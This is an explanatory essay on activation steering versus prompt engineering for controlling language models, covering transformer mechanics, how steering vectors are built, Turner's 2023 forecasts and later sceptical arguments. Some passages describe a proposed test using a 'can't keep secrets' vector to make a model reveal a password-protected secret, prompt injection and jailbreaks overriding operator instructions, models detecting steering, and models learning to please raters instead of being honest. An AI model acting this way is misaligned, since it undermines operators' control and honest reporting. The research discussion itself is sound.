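# Activation steering and prompt engineering as ways to control foundation models: forecasts and evidence

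## How a prompt and an activation edit each change a model's output

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many purposes. The best-known kind is the large language model, which continues text. Operators usually want some control over a model, for instance to keep it polite or stop it from giving dangerous instructions. *Prompting* and *activation steering* both offer control without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Prompting controls the model through the text it receives, which can include instructions, worked examples, or a system prompt that the operator places ahead of the user's text. Prompt engineering is the skill of writing such text well. Activation steering changes the numbers that the network computes between input and output, without changing the text. Since 2023 researchers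 have disagreed about which method will matter more, and much of that disagreement stems from how each works inside the model.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called the embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer.

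Each layer makes two additions to the stream. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, slightly simplified, with h for the activation of token i:

h̃ = h + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

h(next layer) = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. In the text "The capital of France is", the last token's stream starts with only the embedding of "is". By the last layer, it has to hold whatever makes "Paris" a likely continuation, and information about France can reach it only through attention.

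An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. A head multiplies each token's activation by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns each match into a positive weight, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(query · keyⱼ / √d)

head output = Σ aⱼ valueⱼ / Σ aⱼ

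Here d is the number of entries in a key. A token's key therefore determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what it passes on. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

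### What a prompt changes

Suppose an operator puts "Answer politely" ahead of a user's question. The weights stay the same, and so do the embeddings of the user's words. The difference is that each later token now has extra keys to match and extra values to draw on. For one head, if everything else stays fixed, the formula above gives the effect of one added token:

new output = (1 − w) × old output + w × value of the added token

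where w is the added token's share of the total attention weight. If the existing tokens have weights that sum to 9 and the new token has a weight of 1, then w is 0.1, and the output moves a tenth of the way towards the new token's value. A head's output is always an average of values. An added token can pull it towards what that token carries, and no further.

The changed head output goes into the streams of the user's tokens and changes their keys and values in the next layer, so the small shifts compound through to the last layer. When the model predicts straight after the last token of a prompt, that token's own stream also feeds the prediction. A prompt keeps affecting the output for as long as it remains in the context, because later tokens keep attending to it. The software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process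 the prompt again for every new token.

### What steering changes

Steering writes into the residual stream directly. In its simplest form it adds a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation of some token at some layer, v is the *steering vector*, and α is the *steering coefficient*, which sets the strength. No head has to attend to anything for this addition to take place. The layers above the edit then read h′ where they would have read h. They also compute keys and values from it, so the edit reaches later tokens by the same route as a prompt does. Zhu and Zhu draw the contrast this way: prompting adds new token representations, while steering modifies ones that are already there. (They also prove that, under restrictive conditions, the two can give a single head exactly the same output.)

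The coefficient can take any value, and a negative one pushes the model away from the trait. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) count this as a difference from prompts, since a token is either in the text or not. Their best-known demonstration subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the result to the model's activations as it continues "I hate you because". One steered continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

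Activation steering requires choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a coefficient, none of which has an obvious default. Turner and colleagues tried a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vector already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of outputs contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. Its effect weakened at later layers. Turner and colleagues also write that the middle layers are generally the most effective, which is somewhat at odds with a peak at layer 6 of 48.

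Turner and colleagues added their vector at the beginning of the text. Many later methods add a vector at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu instead confine the edit to a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the final token of the prompt.

### Where the steering vector comes from

The method of computing a steering vector that takes the least compute uses two prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, record the activations at the chosen layer and subtract one set from the other. This requires no training and works on any machine that can run the model. However, the two prompts differ in more than the intended trait, and the vector includes those other differences too. "Love" and "Hate", for example, also differ in spelling and in the phrases they usually occur in.

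The *difference in means* method averages the activations from many examples with the trait, then subtracts the average from many examples without it. Incidental differences in wording between examples tend to cancel out. According to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), averaging over many contrasting pairs gives more robust vectors than using a single pair. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes this family of methods as the most widely used, and also lists vectors from linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to activations), from unsupervised methods and from training.

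Averaging cannot remove anything that accompanies the trait throughout the examples. If all the polite examples are also long, the vector will include length. *Superposition* makes this worse, because networks store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting examples can therefore include other factors, even where the model represents the target concept as a direction.

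A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of feature directions, of which only a few are active at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Most f values are zero. To steer, one looks for a feature that is active on examples sharing the wanted theme and uses its direction as v. This requires no contrasting examples, but someone has to train the autoencoder and work out what its features represent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the famous case of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they turned it up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

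The remaining method is to train the vector itself. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce a measured error) adjusts v until the steered model gives the desired outputs. This targets the behaviour directly, whereas the subtraction methods rely on a difference between averages to produce it. Training also requires data and backward passes through the network, which the subtraction methods avoid, so it takes more computation. Ostermann and colleagues include in this group *representation fine-tuning*, which learns a small edit to the activations that can depend on the activation itself, while a fixed vector is the same for every input.

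### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to thousands of different activations can change a model's output in a sensible way. The usual explanation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If politeness is a direction, moving an activation along it makes the text more polite, whatever the text is about. Nelson Elhage and others popularised this wording in 2022, and Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

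The hypothesis has a strong form, that all or nearly all features are linear, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Steering requires only the weak form, and only for the feature being steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that a feature can partially satisfy the hypothesis and still be linear enough to steer.

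Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what "linear" has to mean for steering to change one concept and leave the others alone. Write λ for the model's final activation and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so for any two words

log-odds of "queen" over "king" = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

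Adding cv to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by c times v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If that product is positive, a larger c makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". If v is also at right angles to the English–French direction, so that v · (γ(roi) − γ(king)) = 0, the odds between "king" and its French equivalent "roi" stay the same however large c becomes. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector, where it exists, changes the odds for its own concept but not for any concept that can vary independently of it.

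That is the ideal version of steering, but Lee and colleagues observe that the proof covers only the last layer, immediately before the unembedding. Practitioners mostly steer much earlier, with many layers of non-linear computation between the edit and the output. The theorem doesn't cover what those layers do to the added vector. Experiments show that steering can work at these earlier layers, but one has to check this for each concept and model.

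### A worked example

A residual stream with only three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic, and also a problem with it. Suppose that over a set of polite texts the average activation at some layer is (1, 2, 0.5), and over comparable texts without the politeness it is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The difference in means is

v = (1, 2, 0.5) − (1, 0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1.5, 0)

The groups differ only in the second number, so the vector has nothing else in it. (In a real model a trait is spread over very many coordinates, and superposition means that the other entries would not come out as clean zeros.) Now the model is processing a new text, and the current token has the activation h = (0.8, 0.4, 1.0). Say the first number carries the subject of the conversation. With a coefficient of 2:

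h′ = (0.8, 0.4, 1.0) + 2 × (0, 1.5, 0) = (0.8, 3.4, 1.0)

The first number, which represents the subject of the conversation, is still 0.8 after the edit. However, transformers rescale activations before using them. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise activations before each attention and MLP block. This step essentially divides the activation by its length, up to constant factors. The length of h is √(0.8² + 0.4² + 1.0²) = 1.34, and the length of h′ is 3.63, so the first number after division falls from 0.60 to 0.22. The table gives the results for other coefficients.

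| Coefficient | Activation | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.4, 1.0) | 1.34 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.75) |
| 1 | (0.8, 1.9, 1.0) | 2.29 | (0.35, 0.83, 0.44) |
| 2 | (0.8, 3.4, 1.0) | 3.63 | (0.22, 0.94, 0.28) |
| 10 | (0.8, 15.4, 1.0) | 15.45 | (0.05, 1.00, 0.06) |

At a coefficient of 10, the next block's input is almost entirely politeness, with hardly any trace of what the text is about. Strong steering can drown out other information in this way even when the steering vector represents only the intended trait. It also weakens the contributions of later blocks, because their outputs stay roughly the usual size while the residual stream they are added to has a much larger norm.

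The example also shows why a coefficient means little by itself. Its effect depends on how long αv is compared with h, and the typical length of h differs between layers and models. *Angular Steering* argues that vector addition needs careful tuning for this reason, and proposes rotating the activation towards the wanted direction instead. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that changing an activation's length pushes it outside the range that later layers normally receive, and that the distortions accumulate from layer to layer.

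Restoring the length only partly fixes the problem, though. Shrinking h′ back to a length of 1.34 reduces its first number from 0.80 to 0.30, and the next block receives the same direction as it would without the shrinking, because it normalises its input anyway. The experiments in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) are consistent with this. They indicate that concepts are represented mainly in an activation's direction and much less in its length, and two steering methods that both preserve length still differed in how well they preserved output quality.

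### Fine-tuning, the third option

*Fine-tuning* continues training and changes the model's weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of compute. LoRA, a popular form that takes less, trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Fine-tuning is closely related to steering. If training changes a weight matrix from W to W + D, then the output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + Dx, and Dx is a shift in activations. A steering vector is the same shift for every input, whereas Dx depends on x, so fine-tuning can teach a model to behave differently in different situations in a way that one fixed vector cannot. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the correspondence precise for small changes. In its experiments, learned edits to the activations came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as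 many parameters, although the equivalence may fail when the changes are large. The most obvious practical difference is that an operator can switch off a prompt or a steering vector from one request to the next, whereas full fine-tuning produces a different model.

### Where the method came from

The idea of steering with vectors is older than large language models. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". By 2016 researchers working on image generators were adding a "smile" direction to the internal code of a face. Ostermann and colleagues also include the "sentiment neuron" of 2017 in this history. Researchers could make a text model's output positive or negative by fixing the value of this single unit.

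Turner and colleagues name the Plug and Play Language Model (Sumanth Dathathri and others, 2020) as an early forerunner for transformers. It used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations during generation. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and co-workers extracted "latent steering vectors" that could make a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence almost word for word, but each vector needed its own run of gradient descent. Two informal reports followed in 2023, both listed on the forum LessWrong's topic page *Activation Engineering*. In the first, from March, adding a "top-right" vector sent a maze-solving agent towards the top right corner. The second, from 13 May, applied the same kind of method to GPT-2-XL and grew into the activation addition paper. The paper introduced a way to get a usable vector by subtraction, from as few as two prompts and with no optimisation. In the same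 year, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful, which needed dozens of examples and added its vector at every position.

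## The forecast that activation steering would become standard practice

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote the first of the two LessWrong reports of 2023 and led the team behind the second. Both reports contained forecasts as well as results. He began making numerical forecasts about the method in January 2023, when he had seen it work on only a few mazes.

The maze solver was a network of 3.5 million parameters, trained to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner during training. Turner's team ran the network on one maze with the cheese and again without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations about halfway through the network, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. They had computed the vector with the agent on its starting square, yet it also worked when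 the agent was elsewhere in the maze.

This led Turner to what he called the algebraic value editing conjecture. As he worded it in March 2023, the conjecture was that arithmetic on activations can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. His example was a niceness vector, computed from prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies. He was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture, but he recorded probabilities for some narrower claims and later quoted them in full.

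| Claim | At first | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without gradient updates | 60% | 35% | 65% |
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from an earlier vision paper | 70% | 40% | 60% |

The language-model figure fell on 4 March because several other vectors had failed on the maze agent. It rose five days later, after further results and after Turner learned of related work. He was willing to change his forecast a lot after a single experiment. When a teammate objected that a true conjecture should yield more than one vector, he agreed that he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second within a day. His first idea, which he gave a 30% chance of working, produced the top-right vector.

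The two maze vectors could also be combined, which was a major reason for Turner's enthusiasm. An operator who could set each of n non-interfering vectors to strongly positive, weakly positive, off, weakly negative or strongly negative would have 5ⁿ possible configurations, or nearly ten million with ten vectors. In the maze, however, adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector hardly affected it. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

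The 60% was for the claim that the method *can* modify values quickly, not that it would be adopted. Turner noted that whether it worked "well or deeply or reliably is another question entirely." In March he reworded "values" as decision-making influences, such as a tendency to be nice, which is a looser target.

Turner asked readers for forecasts before his team published its language-model results. Two early respondents put the probability that at least one vector would work in a language model at 85% and 90%. They were less sure that the method would work better in larger models (55% and 75%), and they disagreed about whether the team would claim to have found a truth-telling vector (50% and 10%). Martin Randall turned the questions into markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Turner's team would settle them by its own qualitative judgement. All the questions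 were about whether steering would work, not whether anyone would use it.

### The argument against relying on prompts

In their May 2023 post on GPT-2-XL, Turner and four co-authors gave reasons why steering might be a better way to control a model than prompting. They asked readers to imagine what steering could do with a fraction of the effort already put into prompt engineering.

Their most practical argument was that a long system prompt uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, while a steering vector uses none of it. Context distillation avoids this problem by training the model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. But it is a form of fine-tuning, and they considered it slower and more expensive than adding a vector.

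The post also listed the adjustable coefficient as an advantage, and its authors hoped that steering would control properties that prompts can't. They reasoned from shard theory, the idea that a trained network has many small goals, each triggered by different situations, rather than one overarching goal. If that is right, the network's weights contain all the goals, and its activations determine which ones are active. Editing the activations might then select a goal directly and set how strongly it operates, whereas a prompt can only describe a situation that triggers it.

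The later version of the paper gives a more concrete argument for the same hope. A model that has learned to imitate both eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain everything needed to write eloquent mathematics. But if its training data contained no eloquent mathematics and it predicts text accurately, it should assign such prose a very low probability after any prompt. Turner and colleagues write that steering "might be able to simultaneously activate" the two sets of internal machinery. They call the general problem an elicitation overhang, meaning that models have abilities that nobody knows how to draw out. The argument is strongest for a model that only imitates its training text. Developers now also train most models to follow instructions, and such a model can treat "write this proof beautifully" as a request, whether or not its training data included many beautiful proofs.

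The boldest argument in the 2023 post was that steering would "generalize prompts". The argument rested on a thought experiment in which the residual streams start as all zeros, so there is no prompt. Adding the embeddings of some text before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, then gives the model exactly what it would have received if someone had typed the text. A prompt is therefore a special case of an activation edit, with the layer, coefficient and vectors fixed. Steering lets someone change each of these, for example by applying a word at half or negative strength, adding it at layer 16, or adding the difference between two texts.

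The equivalence is mathematically correct, but it supports less than it seems to. The edit that reproduces a prompt has a separate vector for every token and takes up as many positions as the prompt did, so it saves no context space. Short or fixed vectors do save space, but the equivalence doesn't show that they can do what a long prompt does. The authors also warned against reading most of their edits as prompts.

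### What the team expected and where it hedged

In the post, Turner listed three conditions that he thought would be enough for a vector to trigger, say, a motivation to be helpful: the weights already contain the machinery for helpfulness, some direction in activation space engages this machinery without disturbing much else, and the activations of some pair of inputs differ mainly along that direction. The first condition meant that steering could never fully replace training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Turner thought the other two were probably true, but he worried about how anyone would know which pair of inputs to use.

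Turner also put 65% on a competent team succeeding, within eight months of serial research, at a test suggested by Tristan Hume. The experimenters prompt a capable model to keep a secret, such as "I hate dogs", unless the user gives a password, and check that the model keeps it. They then look for a "can't keep secrets" vector and add it to see whether the model reveals the secret in a range of situations.

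The test is well chosen because the vector has to override an explicit instruction in the prompt. The forecast is hard to score, though, because it was about what a competent team *could* do within eight months of the post if it worked on the problem. That period ended in January 2024, but its passing neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

The same post also says that the technique might allow only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". It describes the size of the benefit for alignment as highly uncertain, but says that even if the technique helped only modestly, the work would still give useful clues about how GPT-2-XL works inside.

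### The wedding comparison

The post's most striking examples don't help much in judging how strong the method is. The post discloses that the "Love" continuation was picked as the best of 30 samples, and most of the others as the best of three. Its numerical comparison between a steering vector and a word in the prompt is stronger evidence.

The measure is *perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts a given text:

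perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A lower value means the text was more predictable to the model. The authors divided the perplexity with the intervention by the perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means the intervention made the text more predictable.

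GPT-4 wrote the test material, a summary of trends in the wedding industry and another of trends in shipping, and both were split into sentences. The steering vector was the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, added at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. The prompt was the word "weddings" placed at the start of each sentence, with the model unchanged.

| Text | Ratio with steering | Ratio with the word in front |
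|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

For a sentence with a normal perplexity of 20, these ratios would mean 17.5 with the vector and 17.8 with the word on wedding text, and 19.9 with the vector and 22.6 with the word on unrelated text. The two interventions made wedding text more likely by about the same amount, but the word also made the model's predictions about shipping worse, while the vector barely changed them.

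The authors set out to test whether adding a vector does something different from inserting an extra word into the text, and they concluded that it does. They said explicitly that the result was not a test of good prompting. Someone who wanted text about weddings would write an instruction to talk about weddings a lot rather than put only the word "weddings" before a sentence, and someone serious about steering would build a better vector. Elsewhere in the post, however, the authors described steering as more effective and less disruptive than "the equivalent prompt", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a claim that steering is better than prompting in general.

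There are other reasons to be cautious about the second row. A text that opens with "weddings" is usually about weddings, so a model that assigns a low probability to text about freight after that word is predicting correctly. An operator who wants text about weddings would hardly consider this damage. The vector also benefited from a well-chosen layer, while the competing prompt was a single untuned word. In the team's sweep, adding the vector before layer 9 made predictions about shipping significantly worse, but adding it at layers 10 to 17 did not. GPT-2-XL was also not trained to follow instructions, so the test could not show how well a proper instruction would work.

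The later version of the paper comes closer to that, using an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family. Turner and colleagues had it continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Starting from positive reviews, the steered model produced negative continuations 39.5% of the time, against 26.5% with a prompt and 20.7% with neither. In the other direction, the figures were 34.9%, 24.6% and 20.0%. Steering beat the prompt but made the text considerably less fluent, with a perplexity of about 29 against about 18 for the prompted text. A method that combines the outputs of several models reached 47.1% and 45.9% with no loss of fluency.

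The authors' claims had become more modest by then. In an earlier version, their method had seemed to set a record for reducing toxic language. They now reported that stronger methods had since appeared and that theirs did not win consistently across datasets. In comparing steering with prompting, they kept their arguments about context space and the adjustable coefficient, and still thought that steering "may elicit capabilities which prompting cannot". But they conceded that prompting is more flexible and even cheaper, and that having to choose a layer and a coefficient makes steering less convenient for users.

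### "Best practice"

The clearest forecast that steering would become routine came from an advocate of the method in a LessWrong discussion about the uses of activation vectors. The advocate wrote that the vectors already improved models on truthfulness, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking answers, and that these gains added to those from prompting and fine-tuning. If the results held up, the advocate wrote, activation vectors "will become best practice", perhaps in the way that key-value caching became standard for faster inference.

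This forecast is conditional and has no date. It doesn't predict that steering will replace prompts, since its point was that the benefits of the two add up. The comparison with caching suggests that operators would apply steering by default and users would never notice it. But caching became universal partly because the model computes the same thing faster, with almost no trade-off in quality. A steering vector deliberately changes the output, so someone has to decide for each use whether the change is worth the side effects. For steering to spread in the same way, its side effects would have to be small enough that operators stop checking for them.

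Another participant objected that the forecast didn't specify which problem steering would solve. On this view, the competitor was RLHF done well, with continued training as the model meets new kinds of input. This produces average behaviour that looks very good to raters. Another method can beat it when training never finds the best behaviour or when the raters make mistakes. A steering vector could help with the first problem if it needed fewer examples than training does, and with the second if it generalised better from easy cases that people can label reliably to hard ones that they can't. The participant wanted to know which of these the advocate was predicting, and against which baseline.

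I think the forecast should be judged by whether steering vectors improve on what operators would otherwise have done, or add enough to it to justify the trouble. Improving on an untouched model isn't enough to make a vector best practice. The same standard applies to prompts.

### Claims of success and what they cover

In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, and it drew a lot of attention. Turner responded by describing himself as "extremely prescient" about the importance of activation engineering. He said that in January 2023 he had given a 60% credence that it would be "a big deal" for language models.

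He deserves a good part of this credit. Very few people were forecasting anything about steering language models in January 2023, he had little evidence to go on, and he published his numbers, including the drop to 35%. He had also correctly predicted, with 80% confidence, that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of 14 related maze networks. It worked on 13, though ambiguously on one of them, and the remaining network never detoured toward cheese even without the vector.

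But "a big deal" is a broader claim than the prediction he recorded, which was that the method could quickly modify a language model's values without gradient updates. Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that editing activations can dramatically change a large, modern model's behaviour. However, making a model obsessed with a bridge is different from changing how nice or honest it is. The conjecture was also about methods as simple as subtracting the activations of two prompts, whereas Anthropic first had to train a sparse autoencoder. Finally, a public demonstration provides little evidence about routine use.

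In a paper presented at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Ostermann and colleagues ask in the subtitle whether steering is "the next frontier of adaptation". Their argument is mainly about how to classify steering. They propose functional criteria for methods that adapt a trained model, apply them to fine-tuning, prompting and steering, and conclude that steering is a distinct kind of adaptation because it makes local and reversible changes without altering the weights. This is a reason for engineers to consider steering alongside the other options, although prompts are just as reversible. It isn't a forecast that engineers will choose steering.

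None of these forecasts gives a date by which some share of deployed models would use steering, but one Manifold market does concern deployment. In *Does Claude 3.5 have control vector(s) to increase its capabilities?*, traders bet on whether any Claude 3.5 model ran with a control vector (here, a feature turned up during inference) enabled by default. The vector had to be intended to improve capabilities or reliability, either in general or in a domain such as coding. A vector that was active only for certain tasks would also count, unless it was active so rarely that most users never encountered it.

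Traders put the chance at 15%, and the market is still unresolved. It will resolve only if there is decent evidence either way, which Anthropic is best placed to supply. One trader who had bet on "yes" a year earlier sold those shares, saying that no evidence had appeared for either side and that the market would probably end without an answer. The terms also exclude vectors that only adjust tone or style, so even a firm "no" would not rule out other uses of steering at Anthropic.

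## The forecasts that prompting will stay ahead or that the two will be combined

People who expect prompts to stay ahead generally accept that activation steering works, but they doubt that many operators will need it, since a plain request already achieves so much. Other sceptics expect steering to get harder as models improve. Another view is that prompting and steering are closely related, which may mean that they fail in the same ways or that they work best together.

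### Prompting as the default

Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, advised researchers in the field to "always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline," because developers train language models heavily to follow instructions after the models have learned to predict text. An operator who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer can tell it to in a system prompt. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores methods on making a model express a given concept, simple prompts had already scored higher than steering. Wu thought the steering methods published since then were promising but not breakthroughs.

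If he is right about the reason, prompting has an advantage that grows without any work by the operator. Developers have an incentive to improve instruction-following in each new model because their customers rely on it, and those improvements make existing prompts work better. Vectors don't benefit in the same way, because developers don't normally train a model to respond sensibly to a vector added from outside, and a vector computed for one model generally needs recomputing for the next. Developers could add such training, but most customers would have no way to use the result.

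Training might also give prompting one of steering's advantages, the use of bad examples as well as good ones. A difference-in-means vector draws on both, while an ordinary prompt with a few examples includes only good ones. A LessWrong commenter who was sceptical of steering suggested training models to use both kinds when they appear in the prompt. The prompt would list several questions, each with a good and a bad response, and then ask the real question. The commenter hadn't tested this format and suspected that ordinary models might not respond well to it. The commenter also conceded that steering sometimes beats a naive prompt with a few examples, particularly when the examples don't make the intended change obvious. It was unclear how steering would compare with a carefully written prompt, though it might take less fiddling.

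Wu conceded that prompts are vulnerable to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the operator's instructions. He thought steering could be safer when an operator needs to suppress a behaviour dependably, and he cited a trained steering method that withstood jailbreaks that defeated a prompt. But he rejected the common claim that steering is worth using because it takes little compute, since he calculated that the extra compute a prompt needs becomes negligible in long contexts.

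In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Sean Goedecke (2026) explained why he thinks products like ChatGPT have no panel of steering controls. He called steering a "middle class" idea because large AI companies can train the model they want instead, while ordinary users can't steer models that they reach only through text. Users can also get most of what basic steering offers, such as longer or shorter answers, by asking. He disagreed that steering is more direct than prompting, since prompt tokens change the activations too, and he thinks choosing words gives much finer control than editing the activations.

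Goedecke then considered two goals that prompts can't easily achieve. The first was greater intelligence. Prompts used to begin with "you are an expert", but he thought current models have this built in, so the phrase no longer helps. He doubted that a vector would do better. In his thought experiment, someone replaces GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model of the same architecture. The answers improve a lot, but only because the stronger model is now producing them. The second goal was knowledge of a particular codebase, which fills much of the context window when supplied in a prompt. He would be surprised if a vector could hold that knowledge, and he noted that even fine-tuning models on a company's code has mostly failed.

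The thought experiment describes an extreme case, though. A fixed vector carries far less information than a stronger model's full set of activations, so it can't bring in that model's abilities. But Goedecke's argument doesn't rule out that a vector could draw out an ability the weaker model already has and no prompt triggers, as Turner and colleagues hoped for with eloquent mathematics. His account of the large companies is also an outsider's guess, which he qualified with "as far as I know". He asked readers at those companies to email him if they had tried steering to boost capabilities and failed.

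Goedecke wrote on 16 May 2026 that if steering had practical applications, people should find out within six months, which means by mid-November 2026. A programmer known as antirez had built steering into DwarfStar 4, a tool for running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one's own computer. Goedecke thought this model might be good enough for serious coding work, so many engineers could now try steering on a model they would actually use. One sign of practical use would be the open-source community building a shared library of features that users can turn up, much as it already produces compressed versions of popular models. When he wrote, DwarfStar 4's steering was eight days old and offered little beyond a verbosity control, which a prompt can match.

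### The challenge from training

Steering has to compete with training as well as prompting, because developers can also train a behaviour into a model. In the LessWrong thread *Activation vectors are really, really cool*, which also contains the "best practice" forecast, one participant said that steering should improve on RLHF done well, which they expected developers to do by default. Steering would then have to improve a model that had already had this training, which is much harder than improving one that hasn't.

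A longer sceptical comment elsewhere on LessWrong turned this into a prediction. The commenter considered a model fine-tuned on a large set of good demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the measure that matters. If there was plenty of data and the training was well tuned, the commenter would be "pretty surprised" if steering could raise the measure any further. The commenter made exceptions for steering that used information missing from the demonstrations and for tasks selected to suit steering.

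The commenter thought steering might still be useful where examples are scarce. A developer might catch a model doing something egregiously bad and have to redeploy it with only a handful of examples to learn from, so a method that gets more out of each example would be valuable. The commenter expected ordinary commercial and academic work to improve how much models learn from each example in general, but thought this extreme case might be important for safety without mattering much commercially.

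Sycophancy provided a partial test. Turner had claimed that steering could reduce it more than fine-tuning could. A critic replied that Meta probably hadn't bothered to train its model against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would remove it. In experiments that Turner later cited, fine-tuning and subtracting a sycophancy vector each produced rates too low to show whether using both helped further. Steering did add to the effect of fine-tuning when the aim was to increase sycophancy.

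When training has already made sycophantic answers rare, a small test can miss any extra benefit from steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the rate of sycophantic answers from 5% to 0.7%, and adding steering would cut it by about the same factor again, to 0.1%. On 200 test questions, the expected number of sycophantic answers would fall from 1.4 to 0.2, a difference too small to detect in a single run. The experiment therefore supports the critic on the practical point, since training was enough for that task, but it doesn't show that combining the two methods can't help further.

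Defenders of steering also argued against relying on training even when it scores well, because developers don't always get what they trained for. A model rewarded for pleasing raters may learn to do that rather than to be honest. One participant in the thread ranked methods by how much they change the model. Pre-training changes the most, followed by fine-tuning and then LoRA, while adding one vector should "flip a single flag in the program implemented by the network". A developer who steers a model knows that it has learned no new circuits, whereas one who fine-tunes it knows only that it has learned some unknown circuit that fits the data.

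The argument is about how well the developer understands the change, so it would hold even if RLHF and steering scored the same on every benchmark. But the participant made it conditional on finding directions that each represent one concept. Superposition makes features overlap, so a vector may change several at once, and the developer won't necessarily know which.

### The narrowing range

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes a more pessimistic forecast about steering methods that add a single vector. Its author told people who work on steering to "start planning for it failing now."

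Steering needs a coefficient that is large enough to change the model's behaviour but small enough to keep its output coherent. If a model changes its answer at a coefficient of 4 and becomes incoherent at 10, the coefficients between them are usable. If a better model still becomes incoherent at 10 but doesn't change its answer until 9, the usable range is much narrower, and if it doesn't change its answer until 11, no coefficient works. The forecast is that this range will narrow as models improve and eventually close. This could happen even if better models are no more fragile, as long as changing their behaviour takes a larger coefficient.

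The post gives several reasons to expect this. Models are getting better at understanding text they have already produced, so a steered model is more likely to detect and correct errors in its answer. Models can also weakly detect steering, and fine-tuning can easily strengthen this ability. In replies to comments, the author also suggested that larger models store facts more redundantly across more layers, so a simple vector can't easily override them. In a small experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models, the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer the vector was meant to produce.

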